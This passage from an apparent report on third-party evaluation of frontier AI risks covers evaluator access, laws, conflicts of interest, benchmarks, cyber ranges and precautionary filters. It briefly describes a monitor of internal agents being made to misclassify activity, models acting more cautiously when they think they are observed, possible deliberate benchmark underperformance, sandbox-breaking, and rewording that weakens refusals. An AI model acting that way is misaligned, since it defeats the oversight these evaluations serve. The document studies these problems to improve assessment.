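Evaluators may need legal permission as well. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warns in *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* that outside researchers risk legal claims for breaching copyright, contracts or terms of service. Some people who sent the agency comments proposed a "safe harbor", a rule that would protect such research from liability.

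| Need | Public benchmark | Scenario model | Uplift trial | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Public interface, or a version without safeguards to measure ability | None if suitable scores are public | Version without safeguards | Version without safeguards |
| Domain specialists | To write and check the tasks | Throughout | To design the tasks and judge the results | To build the network and interpret the runs |
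| Sensitive information | Usually none | Attack records, and possibly details of weapons | Details of dangerous procedures | Attack routes, which have to stay secret |
| Secure facilities | None | Secure storage for sensitive scenarios | A suitable laboratory for biology | A network isolated from the internet |
| Legal permission | The developer's terms of use | Rights to any confidential data | Ethics review, safety rules and the developer's agreement | The developer's agreement |

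The scenario model requires the least from the developer. SaferAI built its nine cyberattack models from public statistics, published scores and experts' estimates. A benchmark is even easier to run, but only because someone else has already done the specialist work.

### What each group can do alone

#### Large developers

A large developer can test an unreleased model without its safeguards, inspect its own systems and hire specialists, so it can run any of the four methods. But it can't independently assess its own work. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice of companies writing their own tests and grading themselves.

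Developers also depend on others for information. They rarely have access to a rival's model without its safeguards, so they can't compare its full capabilities with those of their own. To build a scenario model, they need facts about attackers that police forces, intelligence services and victims may be unwilling to share.

#### Small developers and open-weight publishers

A small developer can run public benchmarks and enter the scores into somebody else's scenario model. It usually can't afford an uplift trial. But if a larger company has published the results of one, along with its model's scores, the small developer can use a relative capability assessment to argue that its own weaker model would help novices no more than the larger company's model did.

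Open-weight publishers give outsiders unusually good access to their models. Anyone who downloads a model can examine its internals and train it to stop refusing, without asking the publisher. This access allowed AISI to compare GLM-5.2 with closed models on its cyber range. But evaluators who rely on the public download can start only after the release, when the publisher can no longer recall the model. The publisher may also keep its training data and internal test results private.

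#### Government institutes

AISI builds its own ranges, and it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off. A government institute is also better placed than a company to use secret intelligence about attackers. But AISI needed OpenAI to supply the model and disable the filters.

A government connection doesn't guarantee an evaluator enough access. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names three evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. One is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the other two are the non-government organizations Apollo Research and METR.

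#### Independent evaluators

Independent evaluators can build scenario models, write benchmarks and run trials if someone funds them. Their main difficulty is access. Hong and colleagues used filter-free models from three developers in their laboratory trial, which would have been less complete if any of the three had refused. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. That makes it hard for newcomers to enter the field, which consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

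### How much time evaluators get

Before OpenAI released Astra, SecureBio had four business days to evaluate the model's biological abilities. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, NPR reported. A short assessment can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, but finding none in four days is much weaker evidence of its absence than finding none in 20.

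Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that companies often give outsiders 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. That's enough time to run a benchmark, or a cyber range if it already exists. Twelve runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would take about eight days in sequence, or less than a day in parallel. By contrast, the laboratory trial took eight weeks. Outside evaluators with two weeks can only use tests that they or others prepared in advance.

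Evaluators also had little time after the attack on Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

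### What the rules require

The rules in Europe and the United States differ in whether they regulate the developer, the auditor or both.

| Rule | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk modelling, and model evaluations by qualified independent outsiders | Developers that sign it |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published safety framework and a yearly independent audit of compliance | Large developers of the most advanced models |
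| California SB 53 | Published safety protocols, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Developers of the most advanced models, with some duties only for large ones |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards, a registry and a framework for recognising outside verifiers | Mainly auditors |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

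The EU's Code goes furthest in calling for scenario work. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls on developers to model systemic risks, meaning severe risks that could affect the whole Union. Prandi and colleagues describe the work as a continuing cycle, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers therefore have to repeat some tests and revise their scenario models as evidence comes in, and outside evaluation adds a further cost for each model.

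The Code also lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, for example by exempting them from some reporting. This saves staff time but doesn't reduce the cost of a laboratory or a cyber range. Most small developers don't face the heaviest duties anyway, because those apply to models with systemic risk, which the EU identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

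Illinois requires an annual audit, regardless of how many models a company releases. At a hypothetical $500,000 per audit, a company releasing one model a year would pay $500,000 per model, and a company releasing ten would pay $50,000 per model. The law limits this burden by applying the requirement only to large developers. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, but doesn't test whether its models are dangerous. The company must publish its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It could presumably pass the audit even with a minimal approach, as long as it described that approach accurately and followed it.

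This difference may explain why NPR reported that no law requires third-party evaluations. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that a law requiring them should also specify how extensive they must be. Otherwise companies can dictate the terms, because evaluators have little bargaining power.

The White House accord does not change who holds that power. The executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices. The accord may add no costs for a company that already pays an evaluator, and the others can choose how much to spend.

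### California's laws and the November report

California has moved faster than Washington. SB 53, which took effect in 2026, largely lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls this an attempt to learn more about AI risks before lawmakers commit to detailed rules, with government bodies able to check the companies' claims. One of the report's 13 authors, Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, appears to be Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who has the same name. That is a reason to look for independent support for the report's conclusions.

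In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on third-party AI auditing, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and openness. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before the bill's final passage, described a state commission that would publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards to identify systems that go well beyond it.

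Shared standards could make each assessment cheaper, because auditors and developers wouldn't have to negotiate every test from scratch. Registration adds paperwork for auditors, who will probably pass some of the expense on to developers. Registration could also keep small specialist groups out of a field that already has too few people.

Later that month, Newsom convened four outside experts through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to advise on updating the state's AI safety laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order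 an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get enough access to the models to carry them out, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would address the short deadlines and partial access that evaluators now complain about, at least if the state also defines how much access is enough. It would also raise costs, since continuous testing needs evaluators throughout a model's development rather than for a week before release.

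According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, with the money going to CalCompute, a public computing service. But the surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one, so it would make more sense to charge developers according to their size.

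None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quoted doesn't mention licensing auditors. The L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes Newsom presenting the plan as a template for federal rules.

### Evaluators inside the company

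An embedded assessor works at the developer with roughly the same access as an employee doing similar work. Charnock and colleagues, mostly at the research institute GovAI, argue that some risks are hard to judge in any other way. In a loss-of-control scenario, for example, most of the defences are the developer's own, and someone testing the model from outside can't see whether they work.

METR tried the arrangement at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have spotted this.

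Embedding can also be safer for the developer. A remote evaluator with deep access needs login details that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy the model. An evaluator in the building can use a company computer in a locked room, as European bank inspectors do. Evaluators who already know the systems could also investigate an accident sooner.

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models behave as intended. They want the assessment to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details from the report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, those that nobody deals with would also go to a government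 agency.

They admit that this takes up staff time and that qualified evaluators are scarce. Evaluators would also learn trade secrets, so they might have to wait before joining a competitor. US law imposes a one-year wait on some senior bank examiners who want to work for a bank they examined.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) responded to such promises by arguing that access alone does not produce evidence, and the two pilots support that distinction. METR's test at Anthropic produced evidence because the evaluator attacked the monitoring system and recorded what got through. The evaluators at OpenAI also worked on site, but they could settle fewer questions because they had no access to the model and no direct access to the infrastructure data. A company could truthfully announce that it has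 embedded evaluators in either case, so outsiders who want to judge the result have to know what the evaluators tested, what the company refused them and how they reached their conclusions.

Other critics think that embedding could make evaluators less independent. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo fears that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. But he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is difficult to give them that access without risking their independence. Rotating the evaluators, or having colleagues outside the company review their findings, might help.

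Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, are also wary of the company's right to redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company would not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. But "proprietary information" could cover a great deal, and readers can't judge whether a deletion was justified without seeing the deleted text. California's proposal to give regulators the full text is a better safeguard than the company's promise about the public version.

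Embedded evaluators may not see a model's normal behaviour. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an employee of an AI company. The average effect was small, but an evaluator using a staff account might trigger it.

### Who pays the evaluator

Outside evaluators often sign contracts with the companies they assess. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted.

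A developer can get an unsafe system passed by shopping around, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 30 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires three and publishes only the best result has a 66 percent chance of getting a false pass (1 − 0.7³).

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Pooling would break the link between a particular verdict and a particular fee, but METR would still have a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It says it takes no payment from them but has disclosed that it benefits from free use of their products and from access to unreleased models. A METR employee, Rif Saurous, told California legislators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the companies.

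The November report suggests that state officials consider assigning evaluators, which would address more of the problem. Developers could then not choose a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one, provided the law also guaranteed access. Officials would need enough expertise to assign evaluators well, and companies might respond by lobbying them.

Personal and commercial ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose for an embedded evaluation partnership in September, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. That justifies ties between former colleagues better than it justifies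 Accenture's commercial interest. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to use several evaluation groups, which should disclose conflicts of interest and keep control of what they publish.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy the law. But voluntary audits let a company do even less, or nothing, so his warning is mainly an argument for setting high standards for compulsory audits.

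### Developers model, experts audit, regulators compare

Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to build scenario models that cover the whole route to harm and account for links between the steps. Independent experts would audit the models. Regulators would then compare the estimated risk with limits set beforehand to decide whether to certify a system for release.

The proposal gives each group the part it can do best. The developer knows its system, the auditor has less reason to make the results look good, and a public body decides how much danger the public should accept. Other dangerous industries work in a similar way. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that the established industries often make risk modelling compulsory and tie it to international standards.

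Setting the limit would be difficult. Suppose regulators allowed a yearly probability of 0.5 percent for an engineered epidemic. Righetti's estimate with AI assistance, 1.0 percent, would exceed that limit. But the range for the estimate without AI reaches 1.4 percent, so if regulators used the top of the range, the risk would be over the limit before anyone released a model. They would have to specify whether the limit applies to the best guess or to a cautious upper estimate, and to the total risk or only to the uplift from AI.

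A limit on uplift would also depend on the baseline. If regulators compared each release with rivals' current models, every release might pass even though together they had raised the risk considerably. If regulators used a fixed baseline year, as OpenAI does, the newest company would be held responsible for help that its rivals' models already provide.

Developers and regulators would also have to agree on which harms count. California law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or, for cyberattacks and autonomous AI activity, cause $1 billion in theft or damage. OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, so an attack that killed 500 people would meet the state's definition but could fall well short of the company's. A scenario model built to OpenAI's definition might leave out such an attack.

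An auditor would have to do more than check the arithmetic, because a developer could get under the limit by leaving out a scenario, splitting an attack into too many steps or choosing optimistic experts. To notice this, the auditor would need the raw estimates and test results, and enough knowledge of the attack to see what was missing. SaferAI's check with one forewarned reviewer is little evidence that auditors would manage this. Auditors would also come from the same small pool of specialists that developers need for the modelling.

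Touzet and colleagues don't expect probabilities to be enough. Other industries also have fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely an accident is. Engineers can show that a well-understood machine meets them, but developers don't understand current AI models well enough to do the same. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers, since how much risk to accept is a political question that better modelling can't answer.

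## Choosing between the methods and combining them

A benchmark and a scenario test can produce opposite results for the same generation of AI systems. The two tests may measure different skills, people may use the systems badly, one test may have used older systems, or a trial may have been too small to detect a real effect. An assessor who knows the reason can tell which result to rely on.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

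SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical virology, some with images, and focuses on finding out why an experiment went wrong. SecureBio chose methods that could serve both medicine and weapons work but left out openly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and a system scores only if it selects every true statement and no false one. A random guess has about a 1 in 16 chance of scoring on a question with four statements, and a lower chance on longer questions.

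Virologists find the test hard too, with an average score of 22.2 percent. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. It scored 52.0 percent, more than any of the experts who had taken the test. Some open-weight models also do better than the experts. On the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the VCT, experts score 21.1 percent. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on these questions of 56.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 52 percent for the company's own model, Beam.

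In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. The trial used systems from mid-2025, so the age of the models could explain why its result doesn't match the scores from 2026. But the result also conflicts with scores from 2025. One model had by then outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on the VCT, and Hong and colleagues chose their systems partly for their VCT scores.

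A better comparison is the on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues, whose participants used models from the same generation. On the VCT, ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it. Half of the laboratory participants, by contrast, came from biological subjects. If people with so little background improved this much on screen, poor use of AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the laboratory result.

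Some of the laboratory participants used AI poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and some hardly used the systems. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task on which Hong and colleagues could check this.

The small size of the trial doesn't explain the gap either. A larger trial might have confirmed a modest benefit, but probably not a fivefold one, since the upper limit of Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task was a 2.62-fold gain. On the cell-growing task, a fivefold gain was impossible because more than half of the internet group succeeded.

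That leaves the difference in skills as the best explanation, though the difference is more than one between knowledge and manual skill. Growing cells supposedly takes skills learned from a mentor, yet novices managed it more often than the researchers expected. In the DNA task, the AI systems gave bad advice on choosing materials, a step participants could do at a computer. A VCT question contains the relevant details and lists the correct answers among the options, whereas a novice in the lab has to notice what went wrong, describe it to the AI system and judge whether the reply makes sense.

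Results from other tests also suggest that AI helps mainly with finding information. In one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper they most needed. Participants with AI scored 53.4 percent and those without it scored 58.2 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful. This is weaker evidence than the VCT result because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

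A model that answers questions well may not do well even at other tasks on a computer. Among 13 open models, Beam came first on SecureBio's questions about human pathogens but eleventh on both tasks that required designing DNA fragments with software tools. Each task covered only ten DNA sequences, so the exact ranks mean little, but an assessor who had seen only the question scores would have expected Beam to do much better.

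### Single hacking tasks and whole attacks

In cybersecurity, systems that were good at single steps used to fail at whole attacks. On AISI's simulated company network in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps but completed the whole attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. If each step independently had a 90 percent chance of success, a system would finish a five-step attack 59 percent of the time and a 32-step attack 3 percent of the time.

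The age of the models matters much more here than in biology. By December, GPT-6 Astra had solved a harder range in all 11 of its completed runs and scored 100 percent on Irregular's isolated tasks in attacking networks, so the two kinds of test now largely agree. Chance may partly explain the earlier results, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 percent, but it is unlikely to explain 11 successes in 11 on a range that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved.

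No people took part, so nobody could have used the systems badly, although unsuitable software or a small token budget can limit a model's performance in a similar way. The skills still differ, because the range had no defenders and so did not test evading detection, on which Astra scored only 52 percent.

Scores for finding software faults are another kind of isolated result. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known security faults in a test by its developer, Anthropic. Finding a fault is only the start of an attack, and because these faults were already public, the model's training data may have described some of them.

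### Whether attackers would use the ability

Even a complete attack in a simulation doesn't show that criminals would use AI this way, or how much damage they would do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) criticises researchers who treat success on hacking tasks as direct evidence of risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who both work at Cisco, want assessors to also consider how attractive an AI's ability is to attackers. An ability is more attractive if it cuts attackers' costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new and how many more people can carry it out.

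They tried this approach on chatbots that help hackers with everyday technical problems. They wrote 100 requests based on the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and worded them neutrally, as a real attacker might. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90 to 99 percent of the requests and gave correct answers to 33 to 55 percent. The same models complied with only 8 to 34 percent of the blunter requests in an existing benchmark. Tests with obviously malicious prompts can therefore make refusals look much more protective than they are.

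Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk moderate, although an assessor with only these scores might call it high. They reasoned that the chatbots mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill. They also pointed to phishing, where the FBI recorded no notable rise in reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, even though AI systems had been able to write convincing scam emails for some time. Another organisation's phishing count fell sharply when a free service for registering web addresses closed, which suggests that writing the emails was not what had limited the scammers.

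The critique is right that ability is only one part of risk, but "moderate" is a judgement without numbers to support it. None of the 100 requests was about getting into a network or spreading through it, and the models are now far out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they might become more concerned if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate on their test.

Scenario-based assessments can also contradict one another. SaferAI's models showed the largest rise in risk for phishing by amateurs, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw little sign of a rise for that kind of attack. Neither finding is conclusive, because SaferAI's estimate came from simulated experts and Lukošiūtė and Swanda's phishing records end in 2024.

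Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider an objection to their own position: nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing could provide an early warning. They accept that their framework is incomplete but reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities. Both points are reasonable, and together they support testing broadly where it takes few resources and saving more intensive work for cases that look worrying.

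### A cheap test first

In a staged assessment, assessors give every model a cheap test and then run a scenario test on those it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have 20 models, of which 2 are dangerous. A benchmark costs $5,000 per model, catches 95 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30 percent of the others. Each scenario test costs $500,000 and, for now, never makes a mistake. The average number of flagged models is

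2 × 0.95 + 18 × 0.30 = 7.3

and the total cost is

20 × $5,000 + 7.3 × $500,000 = $3.75m

Running the scenario test on all 20 models would cost $10 million. Screening with the benchmark first saves money but misses an average of 0.1 dangerous models, or one for every 200 models assessed. Only about a quarter of the models it flags (1.9 of 7.3) are dangerous.

| Approach | Scenario tests | Total cost | Dangerous models missed |
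|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario test for every model | 20 | $10m | 0 |
| Staged | 7.3 | $3.75m | 0.1 |
| Staged, with a stricter benchmark that catches 99% and wrongly flags 60% | 12.8 | $6.49m | 0.02 |
| Staged, with a saturated benchmark that flags everything | 20 | $10.1m | 0 |

Once the benchmark saturates and flags every model, the assessors still pay for 20 scenario tests, so the $100,000 they spend on the benchmark is wasted.

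Staging saves $62.5 million for each dangerous model missed. That saving is not worthwhile if the expected damage from a missed model is higher. A one in a thousand chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, for example, is $100 million of expected damage. For the worst risks, it can therefore make sense to use the stricter benchmark or skip the screening.

The scenario test may be the weaker stage. Suppose, again with an invented number, that it detects a real danger only 28 percent of the time. Staging would then identify an average of 0.53 of the two dangerous models, and testing every model would identify 0.56. Either way, the assessors would clear about three-quarters of the dangerous models, so they should pay for a larger trial before they worry about the benchmark.

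Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a benchmark catches, because so few models have been confirmed to be dangerous. The mistakes may also cluster, since if one model deliberately underperforms on the benchmark, closely related models may do the same.

A benchmark can stop helping assessors decide which models to flag long before it saturates. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice question sets on biological risk had saturated and named the VCT as an exception. But an assessor who flags every model that outscores experts would now flag nearly all of them. On SecureBio's human pathogen questions, all 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, above the expert reference of 31 percent. Those scores still leave room to measure improvement.

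### What developers do now

The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence much like this one. For a model well behind the leaders, comparing benchmark scores is usually enough. If the comparison can't show that the model is below a capability threshold, the developer tests for a remaining bottleneck, such as laboratory skill. If specialists can't identify one, the developer runs a threat simulation, which can also help it judge whether its planned safeguards are adequate.

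The Forum treats the order as a guide. Developers may run several kinds of test at once, or run an uplift trial early to check whether the supposed bottleneck stops people. An early trial would reduce one of the main weaknesses of staging, which is that a wrong assumption at the start affects every later decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar division. The company can repeat automated tests often, and certain scores on them suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Deeper assessments, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, then provide further evidence on whether it has.

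Anthropic combines new tests with comparisons to its earlier models. It has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because its results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1 and it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, reports that Anthropic had used both automated tests and tests with people for that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, had relied on a similar comparison and concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one.

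These comparisons save a lot of work, but small differences add up. If each new model were 5 percent more capable than the one before, every comparison would show a small change, yet the tenth new model would be 63 percent more capable than the original. Evaluators can prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that was fully assessed, and by repeating the full assessment after a set amount of improvement.

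The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new threshold may be more precise, but a result that might have met the old one now falls short. Outsiders who compare Anthropic's conclusions over time have to check which definition applied.

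Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological weapons risk "Limited", although the model beat the expert reference on all four knowledge tests the company reported. The company also compared Beam with 12 other open models, several of which did better on most of the tests. This comparison supports the claim that Beam adds little to what people can already download, but it doesn't show that the total risk from such models is low.

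### Safeguards as a precaution

A developer that can't rule out danger can act as if the model were dangerous, instead of running an expensive trial or releasing the model unprotected. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop weapons. Anthropic therefore switched on its "ASL-3" protections without having established that they were necessary. These included measures to stop the model from assisting with certain weapons-related tasks.

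This approach is much faster than a laboratory trial. Filtering mainly burdens people with legitimate requests, because there are so many more of them. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. It stops 95 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones, or about 210 legitimate requests for each malicious one. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is typical of searches for something rare.

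Anthropic's recent changes suggest that a developer may later consider many of these blocks unnecessary. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 had about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. If Fable 5.1 blocked requests as often as the loosened Fable 5, then Fable 5.2 has only about 9 percent as many blocks as the original Fable 5. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before.

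Fable still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic softens the effect by having a different model, Opus 5, answer the blocked requests. Organisations can also apply for access to Mythos, which uses the same underlying model as Fable but has looser safeguards. Vetting users takes staff time, but it lets more researchers work without opening Mythos to everyone.

Precautions can also fail. SecureBio found that it could weaken some of GPT-5.5's refusals by making a request sound harmless, and that some refusals still contained useful parts of the answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Current safeguards may well be stronger, but an assessor still has to test them before giving a developer credit for them.

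For open-weight models, precautions are even weaker, because users can train the model to stop refusing. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Ordinary users therefore don't get help with some harmless requests, while a capable attacker can remove the refusals.

A developer can also take precautions before it trains a model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and delayed its next model by at least six weeks. That is a long delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

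Precautionary safeguards work best when they give a developer time to run a test. If the developer never runs it, the safeguards may burden biologists for years over a danger that doesn't exist. The developer may also come to rely on a filter without knowing how much harm would follow if someone got past it.

### Which test to run next

A scenario model can help assessors decide where to spend their remaining money. Murray and colleagues suggest finding the model's largest sources of uncertainty and running the tests that would reduce them most. In this invented example, experts have given a 90 percent range for each factor.

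| Factor | Range | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 50 to 200 | 4 | 13.5% |
| Chance of success | 2% to 50% | 25 | 73% |
| Harm per success | $0.5m to $2m | 4 | 13.5% |

If the factors are independent and each range is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the ratio *R* between the top and bottom of the range for the total follows from the ratios for the three factors:

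(ln R)² = (ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)² + (ln R₃)²

Here *R* is about 43, so the high estimate of the yearly loss is about 43 times the low one. If an uplift trial narrowed the estimated chance of success to between 5 and 20 percent, the ratio for that factor would fall from 25 to 4, and *R* would fall to about 11. A survey of past attacks that halved the ratio for the number of attacks, from 4 to 2, would reduce *R* only to about 36. The trial is clearly more informative, but the survey might still be worth doing first if it cost very little.

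Reducing uncertainty is only useful if it could change a decision. If even the lowest estimate of the loss is high enough that the developer would add safeguards, it can add them now and skip the trial. A less informative test can be the better choice if its result would determine whether the developer releases the model.

Sometimes the most useful thing to measure is cost rather than ability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend recording what a task costs with and without AI. They cite a METR analysis which found that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could complete. A difference that large could make previously unprofitable attacks worthwhile, and so increase the number of attempts even if the chance of success stays the same.

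This way of choosing tests depends on experts giving ranges that reflect their actual uncertainty. If they are too confident about the number of attackers, that factor will look settled and nobody will investigate it. If the risk model omits a route to harm, this method will never select a test for it. Assessors therefore need to keep some of the budget for broad benchmarks and open-ended red-teaming, even when the risk model points to more specific tests.

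### Matching the method to the question

The right method depends on what the assessor has to decide.

| Question | Suitable method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new model more capable than the last one? | The same benchmark, with the same software around both models | Saturation, and small gains that add up over several models |
| Which of many models need closer study? | A cheap benchmark that flags models at a low score | A rule that ends up flagging every model |
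| Does a particular obstacle still stop novices? | A bottleneck assessment | Specialists may have picked the wrong obstacle |
| How much does the model help people? | An uplift trial | Too few participants, and models that soon go out of date |
| Can the model carry out a long attack alone? | A cyber range | Missing defenders, and limits on the model's budget |
| Does the model break rules without being asked? | Staged behavioural scenarios | The model may recognise the test |
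| How much harm might follow in a year? | A scenario model with expert estimates | Missing routes, and experts who are too confident |
| Which test should come next? | The ranges in a scenario model | Whether any likely result would change the decision |
| What if there is no time for a proper test? | Precautionary safeguards, with a test to follow | Blocked legitimate work, and safeguards that nobody has tested |
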